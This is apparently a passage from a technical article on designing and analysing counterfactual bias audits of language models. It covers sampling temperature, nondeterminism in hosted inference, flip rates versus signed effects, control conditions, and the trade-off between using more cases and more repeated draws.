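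The main argument against auditing at temperature 0 is that a model follows a different decision rule there than at temperature 1. If an employer's system samples its answers, its applicants face the probabilities in the first row of the table, but an audit at temperature 0 would measure those in the last row. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore advise auditors to use the deployed system's settings.

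How much temperature changes the average directional effect depends on where the gaps lie. Suppose 1,000 résumés have gaps spread evenly from −10 to 10, and a name lowers every gap by 0.6. At T = 0, the 30 résumés with gaps between 0 and 0.6 change from yes to no, so the average effect is −3 points. At T = 1, hundreds of résumés with gaps near 0 each lose some probability of a yes, and these losses also add up to about 30 interviews, which gives the same average effect.

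Sampling makes that average harder to measure. At T = 0 the example produces 30 discordant pairs, all in the same direction. With one draw per condition at T = 1, about 66 résumés would get a yes only under the first name and about 37 only under the second. The standard error would be about 1.0 percentage point at T = 1 and 0.5 at T = 0.

But real gaps may not be evenly spread. If all the applicants were like the strong one in the table, an audit at T = 0 would miss the effect, and if all were like the borderline one, it would exaggerate the effect nearly sevenfold. An auditor who doesn't know how the gaps are distributed therefore can't rely on temperature 0 to give the average effect in a system that samples.

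Temperature 0 is the right choice when the deployed system uses it. The auditor can also use it for a low-compute first pass to find cases near the decision boundary, then run those cases repeatedly at the deployed temperature.

### Why hosted models still vary at temperature 0

Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested a hosted model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, through the commercial provider Groq. At temperature 0, its answers to an unchanged case still differed in 22 of 960 comparisons, or 2.3 percent. That was roughly three-quarters lower than the rate at temperature 1, which was about 10 percent. The interval for the 2.3 percent includes zero because all the disagreements came from a few vignettes, but a fully deterministic service would have produced none.

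The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the logits.

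Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the order of additions varies mainly because the size of the *batch* varies, meaning the group of requests that the server processes together. The software splits up its additions differently for large and small batches, and the size of a batch depends on how many other customers are using the service at that moment, which an auditor can neither see nor control. A common explanation is that the cores of a graphics processor finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but the paper argues that this is not the main cause. In its test, the same large matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave exactly the same result each time.

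More recent work also links variation between reruns to batching. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) traces one example to code in which the batch size determines how many pieces the software divides a sum into. *DiFR* (2025) describes another source of variation in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch.

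These differences are tiny, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they change the chosen token only when the two highest logits are close. A change of name is also most likely to flip those cases, so an audit can confuse the two effects. If a hosted model at temperature 0 accepts Emily Walsh and rejects Lakisha Washington, the auditor should rerun both versions before attributing the difference to the name.

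People who control the server can reduce this variation. Thinking Machines Lab has written *batch-invariant* routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) confirms that they remove the variation but reports a substantial loss of speed, with one routine up to seven times slower than the standard version. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, propose storing the model in 16-bit numbers but calculating in 32-bit, which makes rounding errors much smaller.

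Żatuchin warns that providers can also change their equipment or software without changing the model's name. In the Groq test, 400 calls returned 48 different system fingerprints, which are labels for the configuration that handled the request. A floor measured last month may not apply to this month's audit, so auditors should rerun unchanged cases alongside the paired comparisons.

### Fixing the random seed

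Some services accept a *seed*, a number that determines the sequence of random numbers used for sampling. Giving both versions of a case the same seed can make a paired comparison more precise. Suppose the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers yes if that number is below the model's probability of yes. If that probability is 0.8 for one version and 0.7 for the other, the average effect is −10 percentage points whether or not the versions share a random number. However, separate numbers produce discordant pairs 38 percent of the time, while a shared number produces them 10 percent of the time, when it falls between 0.7 and 0.8.

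A flip rate measured with shared seeds is not comparable with a floor measured with different seeds. In Young and Matthews' audit, Gemma 3 12B changed its opioid decision in 5.7 percent of pairs when the patient's stated identity changed and the seed stayed the same. Its floor, measured by rerunning unchanged cases with different seeds, was 17.9 percent. Comparing the two rates would wrongly suggest that changing the patient made the model more consistent. With different seeds for the two patients in each pair, the flip rate was 19.3 percent.

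Sharing a seed doesn't always help. In a second study, Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations, each a model with particular settings. Of the 22 that accepted a seed, half showed no benefit from sharing it, including every one with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. This is probably because one different word early in the reasoning changes the text that follows, so the same random numbers then select unrelated words. Young and Matthews inferred the benefit from flip rates and did not check whether the same prompt and seed always returned the same answer.

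*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the randomness of sampling, but that controlling numerical variation from rounding requires changes to the server.

### Taking a majority vote

An auditor can also reduce noise by taking several draws and keeping the most common answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this by splitting each set of ten draws into two groups of five, in every possible way, and comparing the two majority answers. For Claude Haiku 4.5, majority voting lowered the floor from 8.7 to 5.3 percent, a 39 percent reduction (interval 18 to 64). The table compares voting with temperature 0 for the models that allowed both tests.

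| Model | One draw, default settings | Majority of five draws | One draw, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 5.3% | could not be set |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 11.3% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 23.7% | 15.2% | 2.7% |

Voting removes most of the noise only where there was little to begin with. If the model's answer is yes in 90 percent of runs, two single draws disagree 18 percent of the time, but two majority votes of five draws each disagree less than 2 percent of the time. At 60 percent, voting lowers disagreement only from 48 to 43 percent, and at 50 percent it makes no difference. Most of the agent's noise came from decisions near the middle of this range.

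A majority vote also distorts the effect the auditor wants to measure. Suppose a name lowers the probability of a yes from 60 to 50 percent. With a majority vote over five draws, the probabilities are 68 and 50 percent, so a ten-point effect becomes 18 points. If the name instead lowers the probability from 10 to 5 percent, the vote shrinks the five-point effect to less than one point. For a one-word answer, the majority of a very large number of draws would be the answer at temperature 0, so voting moves the audit towards that setting and has the same drawback.

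Unless the deployed system itself takes a vote over repeated draws, the auditor should keep all the draws and estimate p0 or p1 by the share of yeses, k/R. On average, the difference between the two shares equals the difference between p0 and p1, for any number of draws.

### Reading the probability instead of sampling

The model computes the probability of "yes" before the software draws an answer. An auditor who can read that probability doesn't need to sample answers. Anyone running an open-weight model can read it, and some hosted services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The auditor adds up the probabilities of every token that means yes, such as "Yes" and "yes", does the same for no, and divides the yes total by the sum of the two totals.

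For the borderline résumé at T = 1, the auditor could read p0 = 62 percent and p1 = 48 percent from the model's probabilities with two calls, one under each name. With 100 sampled answers under each name instead, the difference would have a standard error of about seven points. Reading the probabilities also shows the strong applicant's four-point loss, which an audit at temperature 0 cannot detect. The auditor can recover the gap as the natural logarithm of P(yes)/P(no) and use the formula above to calculate the result at any other temperature.

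The readings still contain numerical noise from batching. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise by running the same questions through four open-weight models alongside different sets of other questions. The probabilities varied noticeably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less when they were close to 0 or 1. The paper suggests that the probabilities from a single run might be enough to estimate how much this noise affects a model's answers. Repeating a few readings would still be sensible in an audit.

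The method works only if the decision comes first in the answer. When a model reasons before it decides, the probability of "yes" depends on what it has just written. Suppose it writes a favourable assessment of a résumé 70 percent of the time and then says yes with probability 0.99, and otherwise writes an unfavourable one and says yes with probability 0.02. The overall probability is:

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.70

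An auditor who reads the probability at the end of one response sees 0.99 or 0.02, depending on which assessment the model wrote. To get 0.70, the auditor would have to average over every assessment the model might have written, but even a short paragraph has too many possible versions to list. In practice, the auditor can sample complete responses instead.

A short field before the decision causes a milder form of this problem. In one of Young and Matthews' prompts, the model gives a pain rating from 0 to 10 before it chooses a drug, so the probability of a strong opioid depends on the rating. Because there are only eleven possible ratings, an auditor could read the probability of a strong opioid after each one and average the results, weighted by the probability of each rating. The one-sentence rationale comes after the choice of drug and cannot influence it.

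An auditor could switch the reasoning off or ask for the decision first, but either change may alter the decisions. When Young and Matthews switched reasoning on for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it offered opioids to the same set of patients 9 to 13 percentage points less often.

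## Why a flip rate does not measure direction

Subtracting the instability floor from the flip rate usually gives the wrong value for bias, even with unlimited data. If a model changes its answer in 12 percent of pairs when the name changes and in 9 percent when nothing changes, the difference of 3 percentage points is usually not the effect of the name.

### The flip rate and the two floors

Take one case, with one independent draw under each condition. The pair is discordant if the model says yes only under condition 0 or only under condition 1:

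flip rate = p0(1 − p1) + p1(1 − p0)

The floor is 2p0(1 − p0) under condition 0 and 2p1(1 − p1) under condition 1, so the average of the two is p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1). Subtracting that average from the flip rate leaves p0² − 2p0p1 + p1², which is (p1 − p0)². Therefore:

flip rate = average of the two floors + δ²

Bellibatlu and colleagues derive this identity, which also holds for averages over many cases. The table works through three examples.

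| p0 | p1 | Floor, condition 0 | Floor, condition 1 | Average floor | δ² | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

In the top row, the new name doubles the applicant's chance of an interview from 10 to 20 percent, but this adds only one percentage point to the flip rate. The increase is the square of the effect, so small effects barely change the flip rate. An effect of five points adds a quarter of a point, and an effect of two points adds 0.04 points.

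Many auditors rerun only the reference condition, which makes the problem worse. In the top row, they would subtract the reference floor of 0.18 from the flip rate of 0.26 and get 0.08, eight times the true δ². In the middle row, the flip rate of 0.46 is lower than the reference floor of 0.48, although the name changes the applicant's chances by ten percentage points. In the bottom row, the flip rate equals the reference floor, even though the name raises the applicant's chances by 40 percentage points.

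In general, the gap between the flip rate and the reference floor is δ(1 − 2p0). Its sign depends on both the direction of the effect and whether p0 is above or below one half. A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence that a model is fair.

A simulation by Bellibatlu and colleagues illustrates how large the error can be in a whole audit. They took starting probabilities from Claude Haiku 4.5's reruns and raised the probability of a yes by ten points. The flip rate was 12.2 percent and the average of the two floors was 11.5 percent, which leaves 0.7 points for the effect. But the reference floor alone was about 7.8 percent, so an auditor who subtracted only that would have attributed 4.4 points to the change, about six times as much. Most of the excess came from cases the model had always decided the same way, which became unpredictable once their probability of a yes rose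 above zero.

Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, propose a protocol for auditing decisions whose model may later be withdrawn. They warn against comparing an instability rate with an effect on a different scale unless an explicit formula connects the two. For yes-or-no decisions, the identity is such a formula, and it requires the floor under both conditions. Ku and Siddiqui would call a result that does not stand out from the baseline "inconclusive", and the term fits a flip rate close to the floor.

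### Counting flips and subtracting them

A flip rate adds b and c, while the average directional effect subtracts one from the other. Two models can therefore have very different flip rates but favour one group by the same amount.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of emergency triage, Young and Matthews (2026) wrote 9,346 patient descriptions from the records of a Boston hospital, using invented first names. They then made a second version of each with the patient's gender swapped. Five models rated how urgently each patient needed care on a five-level scale, and any difference in level between the two versions counted as a flip. To measure direction for each model, Young and Matthews also divided the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating by the number in which the man did.

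| Model | Flip rate | Ratio, women to men rated less urgent | Net lean against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | +1.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | about 12% | 2.15 | +4.4 points |

The last column is the flip rate times (ratio − 1)/(ratio + 1). DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate is estimated from the width of its ratio's confidence interval. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating almost four times as often as Gemini-3-Flash, but its net lean was about the same size and slightly against men. DeepSeek-V3.1 had by far the strongest lean of the three, with a flip rate close to Gemini-3-Flash's. A hospital choosing by flip rate alone would have had little reason to prefer Gemini-3-Flash to DeepSeek-V3.1.

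A low flip rate is somewhat reassuring because it limits the size of the average directional effect. The difference between b and c, the numbers of flips in each direction, cannot exceed their sum, so a model that flips in 2 percent of pairs has an average directional effect of at most 2 percentage points. An effect of that size may still be too large when the model decides on thousands of job applicants.

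### Effects that cancel

McNemar's test uses the direction of each discordant pair, so it can detect a shift toward one decision even when the flip rate barely changes. But it can miss even large effects if they go in opposite directions.

Suppose a model accepts each of 1,000 résumés with probability 0.5 under the name Emily Walsh. Under Lakisha Washington, the probability rises to 0.8 for 500 of them, perhaps the applications for care work, and falls to 0.2 for the other 500, perhaps those for sales. Each applicant's chances change by 30 points. The expected numbers of discordant pairs are:

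| | b (yes only for Emily Walsh) | c (yes only for Lakisha Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 résumés with δ = +0.3 | 50 | 200 |
| 500 résumés with δ = −0.3 | 200 | 50 |
| All 1,000 résumés | 250 | 250 |

When b and c are equal, McNemar's test shows no difference. The flip rate is 50 percent, the same as the reference floor, so comparing the two shows no difference either.

Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits of 300 cases. When the counterfactual change raised the probability of a yes by ten points in every case, the signed test detected it 94 percent of the time. When the change raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the rest, the test gave a significant result only 5 percent of the time, which is about its false alarm rate. The flip rates were nearly identical, at 12.2 and 11.7 percent.

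If the auditor suspects in advance that the name helps in care work and hurts in sales, they can test each kind of job separately. In the example, a split of 50 to 200 among the care applications would be unmistakable. But trying many divisions after seeing the results would produce false alarms, and the effects may not follow any category the auditor has thought of.

### Estimating the size of effects without their direction

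Repeated draws make it possible to measure effects that cancel. For a single case, let s0 and s1 be the shares of yes answers among R draws under each condition. The difference s1 − s0 estimates δ for that case, but its square overestimates δ² by an average of p0(1 − p0)/R + p1(1 − p1)/R. This happens because chance alone makes the two shares differ, and squaring makes every chance difference positive.

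The auditor can estimate this excess from the same draws and subtract it:

estimate of δ² = (s1 − s0)² − s0(1 − s0)/(R − 1) − s1(1 − s1)/(R − 1)

The divisor is R − 1 rather than R because observed shares understate the noise, as they do in the floor estimate. The formula needs at least two draws under each condition. It is the identity solved for δ², so it gives the same number as calculating the flip rate across all pairs of draws, one under each name, and subtracting the average of the two estimated floors.

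Suppose ten draws produce seven yeses under the first name and four under the second. The squared difference is 0.09. The two corrections are 0.21/9 and 0.24/9, which add up to 0.05, so the estimate is 0.04. Its square root is 0.2, an effect of 20 points, whereas the raw shares differ by 30 points.

For another case, the draws might give seven yeses for one version and six for the other. The estimate is then 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04, although a square cannot be negative. Negative estimates are expected because the estimates for single cases are very noisy, and only their average over many cases is informative. Replacing the negative values with zero brings back the upward error that the correction was meant to remove.

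In the example with the 1,000 résumés, the average estimate of δ² would be close to 0.09, which has a square root of about 0.30. The auditor could report that the name changes a typical applicant's chances by about 30 percentage points, with no net advantage to either name. Subtracting the square of the average directional effect from the average δ² gives the variance of δ across cases, which measures how unevenly the name affects applicants.

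As with the floor, the auditor should compute a confidence interval by resampling whole cases. To test whether the name affects any case, the auditor can shuffle the name labels within each case's 2R draws and recalculate the average, repeating this thousands of times. If the name has no effect, the real labels should produce an average no more extreme than the shuffled ones. The test assumes the auditor interleaved the calls for the two names.

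Small effects are still hard to detect with this estimate. With 100 cases, ten draws per condition and probabilities near one half, the standard error of the average δ² is about 0.007. An effect of five percentage points in every case gives a δ² of only 0.0025, which is too small to distinguish from noise. If all those effects had the same sign, the average directional effect would be much easier to detect, so an auditor should calculate both averages.

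### When the model is deterministic

If the model is deterministic, however, p0 and p1 can only be 0 or 1, both floors are zero, and δ² is 1 for every case whose decision changes. Every discordant pair is then a real response to the changed text.

McNemar's test examines only whether changed decisions favor one name over the other. Suppose a deterministic model rejects 40 of 1,000 applicants only under the name Lakisha Washington and another 40 only under Emily Walsh. The name changed the decision for 80 applicants, a flip rate of 8%, but the test result is as far from significance as possible because the changes are evenly split. Since the model is deterministic, the only randomness in the test comes from which cases the auditor chose.

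If a model's decisions vary between reruns, as they can for hosted models even at temperature 0, the same 40 flips in each direction could all be noise, and the test would give an identical result.

Even if a model is fully deterministic, a flip shows only that the changed text altered the decision, and that text may differ in more than the tested attribute. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) switched sampling off and attributed changes in the urgency rating to a phrase about the patient, such as one describing race, insurance or housing. But the phrase appeared in an extra block headed "Additional Patient Context", which the baseline version lacked. A model that rates patients differently whenever their file has an extra section would produce the same result. A control version with an irrelevant detail in that block would have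 tested this.

### The case for comparing with harmless edits

Because any edit can change a decision, some researchers compare the flip rate for a change of name or gender with the flip rate for an edit that should not matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this comparison. They argue that changing a patient's gender in a text always changes words, grammar and word frequencies too, so every swap combines a change in the attribute with a change in wording.

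The main example uses 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Swapping the gender changed a small DeepSeek model's answers in 14.9 percent of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence changed them in 14.1 percent, a difference well within what chance would produce. For a larger model, the rates were 7.4 and 6.0 percent, and the difference just reached statistical significance.

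Yang and colleagues also show that rerunning the same text is not a sufficient control for this purpose. They repeated an earlier study of medical advice with two Llama models, three questions and four edits. Two of the edits changed the patient's gender markers, and two changed the tone of the text. Of the 24 combinations, 14 produced more change than resampling an unchanged prompt, but 12 of those 14 did not produce significantly more change than a paraphrase.

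The flip rate from a harmless edit can depend on the size of the edit. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of the text that a paraphrase altered from 5 to 60 percent, the flip rate for one question rose from 6 to 14 percent. They therefore match each paraphrase to the gender swap by the number of tokens changed. Changing a two-word name and rewriting a paragraph need separate baselines.

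The method's weakness is that it compares flip rates without accounting for direction. Suppose swapping the gender from male to female always lowers the chance of treatment by ten points, while a paraphrase raises or lowers it by ten points at random. Both edits have a δ² of 0.01, and if their floors are similar, their flip rates will be too, but only the gender swap puts women at a disadvantage. A flip rate that matches the paraphrase baseline therefore shows that the effect of gender is no larger than that of wording, but gender may still be the only edit that consistently shifts decisions in one direction.

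Yang and colleagues found a directional effect that barely changed the flip rate. They gave Qwen3-32B 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses and asked it for each person's profession. Swapping the gender produced only 0.7 percentage points more flips than a paraphrase. But making the person female lowered the logit for "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5 on average, a shift too consistent to be explained by chance. Most of the gaps between the two logits were far larger than 0.5, so the shift rarely changed the answer. Yang and colleagues recommend a signed measure, such as this average shift, when the auditor has a particular direction in mind.

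Yang and colleagues also concede that a paraphrase may alter the meaning of a medical text, which would raise the baseline and hide real effects. There is also a problem of fairness. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), a study of models in hiring, found that every model it tested also reacted to edits unrelated to demographics. The study suggests that this general fragility may cause some of the unfairness, but adds that the impact is still discriminatory. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name is treated unfairly even if changing a synonym could also have led to her rejection.

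### Eleven models and one baseline

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) applied a text-edit baseline on a larger scale. In February 2026 they tested eleven models with problems from a benchmark of 3,000 decisions in ten fields, including sentencing, hiring, lending and investment. Each problem has two versions. Some pairs differ in a demographic detail, such as the name James Smith or Jamal Washington. Others differ in the authority of a source, such as a leading bank's analyst or an amateur investor's blog. The rest state the same fact positively in one version and negatively in the other.

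The average flip rate was 2.2 percent for demographic swaps, 5.0 percent for framing and 5.8 percent for authority. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that researchers have focused too narrowly on demographics, and that the models' safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective.

The flip rates do not support the second conclusion, because Basu and Chakraborty counted flips regardless of direction. Each model answered about 300 of the 3,000 problems in this comparison, so the demographic figure is based on about 24 flips in nearly 1,100 pairs. If all 24 went against the applicant or defendant with the minority name, the average effect would be 2.2 points, about the same as Kline and colleagues found among large US employers. If 12 went each way, the average effect would be zero. A split of 18 to 6 would be significant in McNemar's exact test, with p = 0.02.

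To decide which flip rates exceeded noise, Basu and Chakraborty ran 300 control pairs, 30 from each field, that differed only in punctuation or in one synonym, such as "significant" and "substantial". About 5 percent flipped. They chose these pairs because the resulting flip rate includes both random variation in the answers and mistakes in extracting the decision from the text. They then tested whether the flip rate for each field and type of swap exceeded 5 percent, using the same threshold for all eleven models.

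But GLM-5 flipped in only 1.1 percent of its pairs across all three kinds of swap, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B flipped in 1.3 percent. The identity implies that a flip rate cannot on average be lower than the mean of the two floors, so GLM-5's floor on these problems must be around 1 percent or less. The upper end of the 95 percent interval for its flip rate is only about 3 percent. It seems unlikely that 5 percent of its answers depend on punctuation and synonyms if so few depend on names, sources and framing together.

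The 5 percent baseline is presumably an average over more and less consistent models. It would be too high for the more consistent ones, so real effects would be dismissed as noise, and too low for the less consistent ones, where noise could be mistaken for bias. Qwen3-32B had the highest overall flip rate of the eleven models, 7.7 percent, but without its own baseline we can't tell whether it is the most biased or only the least consistent. The baseline is also uncertain, since 15 flips in 300 pairs give an interval from about 3 to 8 percent, which includes the average flip rate for authority.

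Young and Matthews made a similar choice in their triage audit. Before running it, they decided to infer sensitivity to gender if the flip rate exceeded 5 percent. When they later reran unchanged cases on Gemini-3-Flash, the flip rate was 0.4 percent. A flip rate of 3 percent in the audit would therefore have been more than seven times the noise but still below their threshold for inferring sensitivity.

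Basu and Chakraborty's most convincing result is that swapping the authority of the source changed 22.6 percent of investment recommendations. Even the lower end of the interval, 15.7 percent, is far above any plausible flip rate for a punctuation change. But two other explanations remain. An authority swap replaces a longer phrase than a name swap does, and Yang and colleagues found that larger edits cause more flips. An investor might also reasonably trust a professional analyst more than an anonymous blog, so the model may be responding to a difference in evidence.

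Basu and Chakraborty describe two additional checks, and neither separates bias from noise. In one, they replace random words in each problem 20 times and count the share of problems in which the real swap flips the decision more often than the random ones do. They require this share to exceed 55 percent. But a problem can count only if the real swap flipped its decision, so the share cannot exceed the flip rate. The highest flip rate was 22.6 percent, so no result could pass this check.

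For the other check, they used a language model to compare the reasons given for the two decisions in each discordant pair. They classified a flip as "reasoned" if the reasons did not imply each other, and 80 percent of flips qualified. But a model that produces a yes by chance will usually also write a reason for yes, so we should expect different reasons whether or not the flip was random. In Ku and Siddiqui's reanalysis of credit-style approve-or-decline tests, two Llama models received identical prompts three times at temperature 0. The wording of the reasons changed in 40 of 100 combinations of model and case, and the decision stayed the same in 38 of those.

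### Reruns, harmless edits and sham attributes

An audit can include three kinds of control in which the tested attribute does not change. They measure different things, so one cannot replace another.

| Control | What the auditor changes | What the flips can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | Nothing | Sampling and numerical noise |
| Harmless edit | The wording but not the meaning | Noise and sensitivity to wording |
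| Sham attribute | An irrelevant personal detail, in the place where the tested attribute would go | Noise, sensitivity to wording, and any reaction to the presence of a personal detail |

Answer changes after a harmless edit are hard to interpret without rerunning the unedited prompt. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, found that reordering the options changed a closed model's answers about as often as repeating the question with the options in the same order. Without the reruns, the changes would have looked like sensitivity to the order.

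In the pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, changing the sham attribute, the patient's eye colour, flipped 2 of 24 decisions. Changing the rare word, an invented nationality, flipped 1, and the rerun with the faulty prompt flipped 5. These numbers are too small to rank the controls. The researchers propose accepting a disparity as real only if it exceeds the largest of the three control rates. This rule is strict because the largest of three noisy estimates tends to be too high. As long as it uses flip rates, it can still miss a consistent shift in one direction.

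Comparing signed effects avoids this problem. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) reports a test of five models on the same inputs with the word "White", "Black" or "standing" added to the description of a person. The average change in F1, a measure of accuracy, was +0.025 for "White", +0.102 for "Black" and −0.008 for "standing". Subtracting the change for "standing" gives +0.033 and +0.110, so the presence of an extra word does not explain the shifts. However, "standing" was the only sham word tested, and another might have produced a different change.

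This subtraction is valid because the shared baseline cancels. If p, p1 and psham are the probabilities of a yes with the original text, the attribute and the sham, the effect of the attribute minus the effect of the sham is (p1 − p) − (psham − p) = p1 − psham. The auditor can therefore leave out the original text and use the sham version as condition 0. In the triage audit with the extra context block, the auditor would compare a patient whose block mentions insurance with the same patient whose block mentions eye colour. An audit that swaps Emily Walsh for Lakisha Washington already has a name in both versions, so the closest equivalent to a sham is a swap between two names that suggest the same race and sex.

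## Cases, names, wordings and draws as sources of uncertainty

An auditor who can run 1,000 pairs of model calls might send 1,000 résumés once under each name, or ten résumés 100 times under each name. The second audit gives much weaker evidence about applicants in general. If the name Lakisha Washington happens to hurt three of the ten résumés unusually badly, further repetitions will not average that out, because they all use the same ten résumés.

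### Why more cases beat more draws

For a single case with R draws per condition, the difference between the two shares of yeses, s1 − s0, has a variance around the true δ equal to the average of the two instability floors divided by R. In addition, δ itself differs from case to case. Averaging over N independent cases gives:

variance of the estimated average effect = (variance of δ across cases + mean floor / R) / N

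Adding draws shrinks only the second term in the bracket, while adding cases shrinks both. The table shows the effect for 1,000 pairs of calls. It uses a mean floor of 0.087, which Bellibatlu and colleagues measured for Claude Haiku 4.5, and assumes that δ has a standard deviation of 0.1, or ten percentage points.

| Draws per condition (R) | Cases (N) | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
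| 1 | 1,000 | (0.01 + 0.087) / 1,000 | 0.98 points |
| 5 | 200 | (0.01 + 0.0174) / 200 | 1.17 points |
| 10 | 100 | (0.01 + 0.0087) / 100 | 1.37 points |
| 100 | 10 | (0.01 + 0.00087) / 10 | 3.30 points |

With ten cases, even unlimited draws would leave a standard error of 3.16 points. The 1,000 pairs in the last row give about the same precision as 89 pairs from 89 different cases.

An analyst who treats all 1,000 pairs as independent will report a standard error of about 0.98 points in every row. In the last row, the true standard error is more than three times as large. A test at the 5 percent level would then produce a statistically significant result in more than half of such audits, even if the name had no effect on average.

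The variance of δ belongs in the formula only if the cases represent a larger group. If a hospital wants to know how a model treats ten particular standard cases and no others, the standard error with 100 draws is √(0.087 / 1,000), or 0.93 points, but the result applies only to those ten cases.

Both inputs need checking in a real audit. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured their floor only under the reference condition, but the formula requires the average across both conditions. The standard deviation of δ is assumed here, but an auditor can estimate it from a pilot using the repeated-draws method described earlier.

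### When new cases are expensive

One draw per condition is best for the average effect when new cases cost nothing, but a clinician may charge for every vignette. Let C be the cost of producing a case and c the cost of one pair of calls. N cases then cost N(C + Rc), and for a fixed budget the variance is smallest when:

R = √[(C / c) × (mean floor / variance of δ)]

Suppose a vignette costs $20 and a pair of agent runs costs $0.20. Then C/c is 100, the second ratio is 0.087/0.01 = 8.7, and the best R is about 29. A budget of $2,000 then pays for 77 cases, with a standard error of 1.3 points. With one draw per condition, it would pay for 99 cases, but with a standard error of 3.1 points.

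The exact choice of R matters little, since 10 draws would give 1.4 points and 100 draws 1.5. A rough guess at the standard deviation of δ is therefore enough to choose R.

### A reliability score for prompts

Żatuchin proposes a different rule for the number of draws, from a reanalysis of five studies of which brands language models recommend. The studies contain about 190,000 observations, with 5 to 40 repetitions of each prompt. The rule uses a reliability score, G:

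G = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + noise variance / R)

A G close to 1 means that averages over R draws would rank the prompts in nearly the same order if someone repeated the study.

The first version of the paper recommended 5 to 7 runs for exploratory work, 10 to 12 for confirmatory work and 15 to 20 for rigorous work. Żatuchin has withdrawn these recommendations because the scores behind them came from synthetic data that had replaced the study data in the analysis code. In the real data, 250 different questions had a G of 0.96 at five runs, and one or two runs were enough to reach 0.80. For five versions of a single question about gifts, G at five runs was only 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52, and the data were not sufficient to determine how many runs were necessary.

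Żatuchin now recommends a pilot of about ten runs, then setting the number of runs to R = 4 × noise variance / variance between prompts, which gives a G of 0.80. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which sells a product that uses the protocol, and all five studies came from the same research group. A preregistered check on three outside datasets, in which 37 of 39 predictions of reliability held up, is therefore more persuasive than the reanalysis itself.

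However, G does not measure the precision of a paired contrast. In the earlier example, the model accepts half the résumés 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. The variance between résumés is 0.16 and the noise variance is 0.09, so the rule gives 2.25 draws, which rounds up to three. With three draws, the estimated effect of a name on one résumé has a standard error of √(0.18 / 3), or 24 percentage points. G is high because the résumés differ in strength, but pairing removes that variation. The precision of the average effect also depends on N, which does not appear in G.

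Żatuchin makes the same distinction and simulates the second problem separately. With one prompt and five runs under each of two conditions, a standard test detected a large difference only 15 to 19 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time took 15 to 25 runs.

### Names and wordings

An audit that uses one name for each group cannot separate the effect of race from the effects of those two particular names. The model may associate Emily Walsh with a novelist, or its training data may include text about a successful executive called Lakisha. Adding more résumés does not solve this problem, because the same two names appear on all of them.

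The wording of the instructions can matter too. A model may react to names when the prompt asks for "a good cultural fit" but not when it lists the required skills. With M names per group and W wordings, spread evenly over the cases, the variance is roughly:

(variance of δ + mean floor / R) / N + 2 × variance between names / M + variance between wordings / W

The formula leaves out interactions, such as a name that matters only for certain jobs. The new wording term measures only how much the effect changes from one wording to another, because a wording that raises acceptance rates equally in both conditions cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other. The new name term measures how much acceptance rates vary among names in the same group. Each name appears in only one condition, so this variation doesn't cancel. It adds to the uncertainty once for each group, which explains the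 factor of 2.

Suppose names within a group have acceptance rates with a standard deviation of two percentage points. With one draw per condition, a single wording, and the floor and standard deviation of δ used above, the standard errors are:

| Names per group | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 2 | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |
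| 50 | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |

With two names per group, using ten times as many cases reduces the standard error only from 2.2 to 2.0 points. Adding eight names per group would reduce it far more, with almost no extra effort.

Young and Matthews used two names per group in their pain-management audit. With two names, an auditor can see whether both move the decision in the same direction, but cannot conclude much about the group. If each name's average acceptance rate counts as one observation, the audit has four observations, and a 95 percent confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors to either side instead of the usual 1.96. In the example with 1,000 cases, that is nearly ten percentage points to either side.

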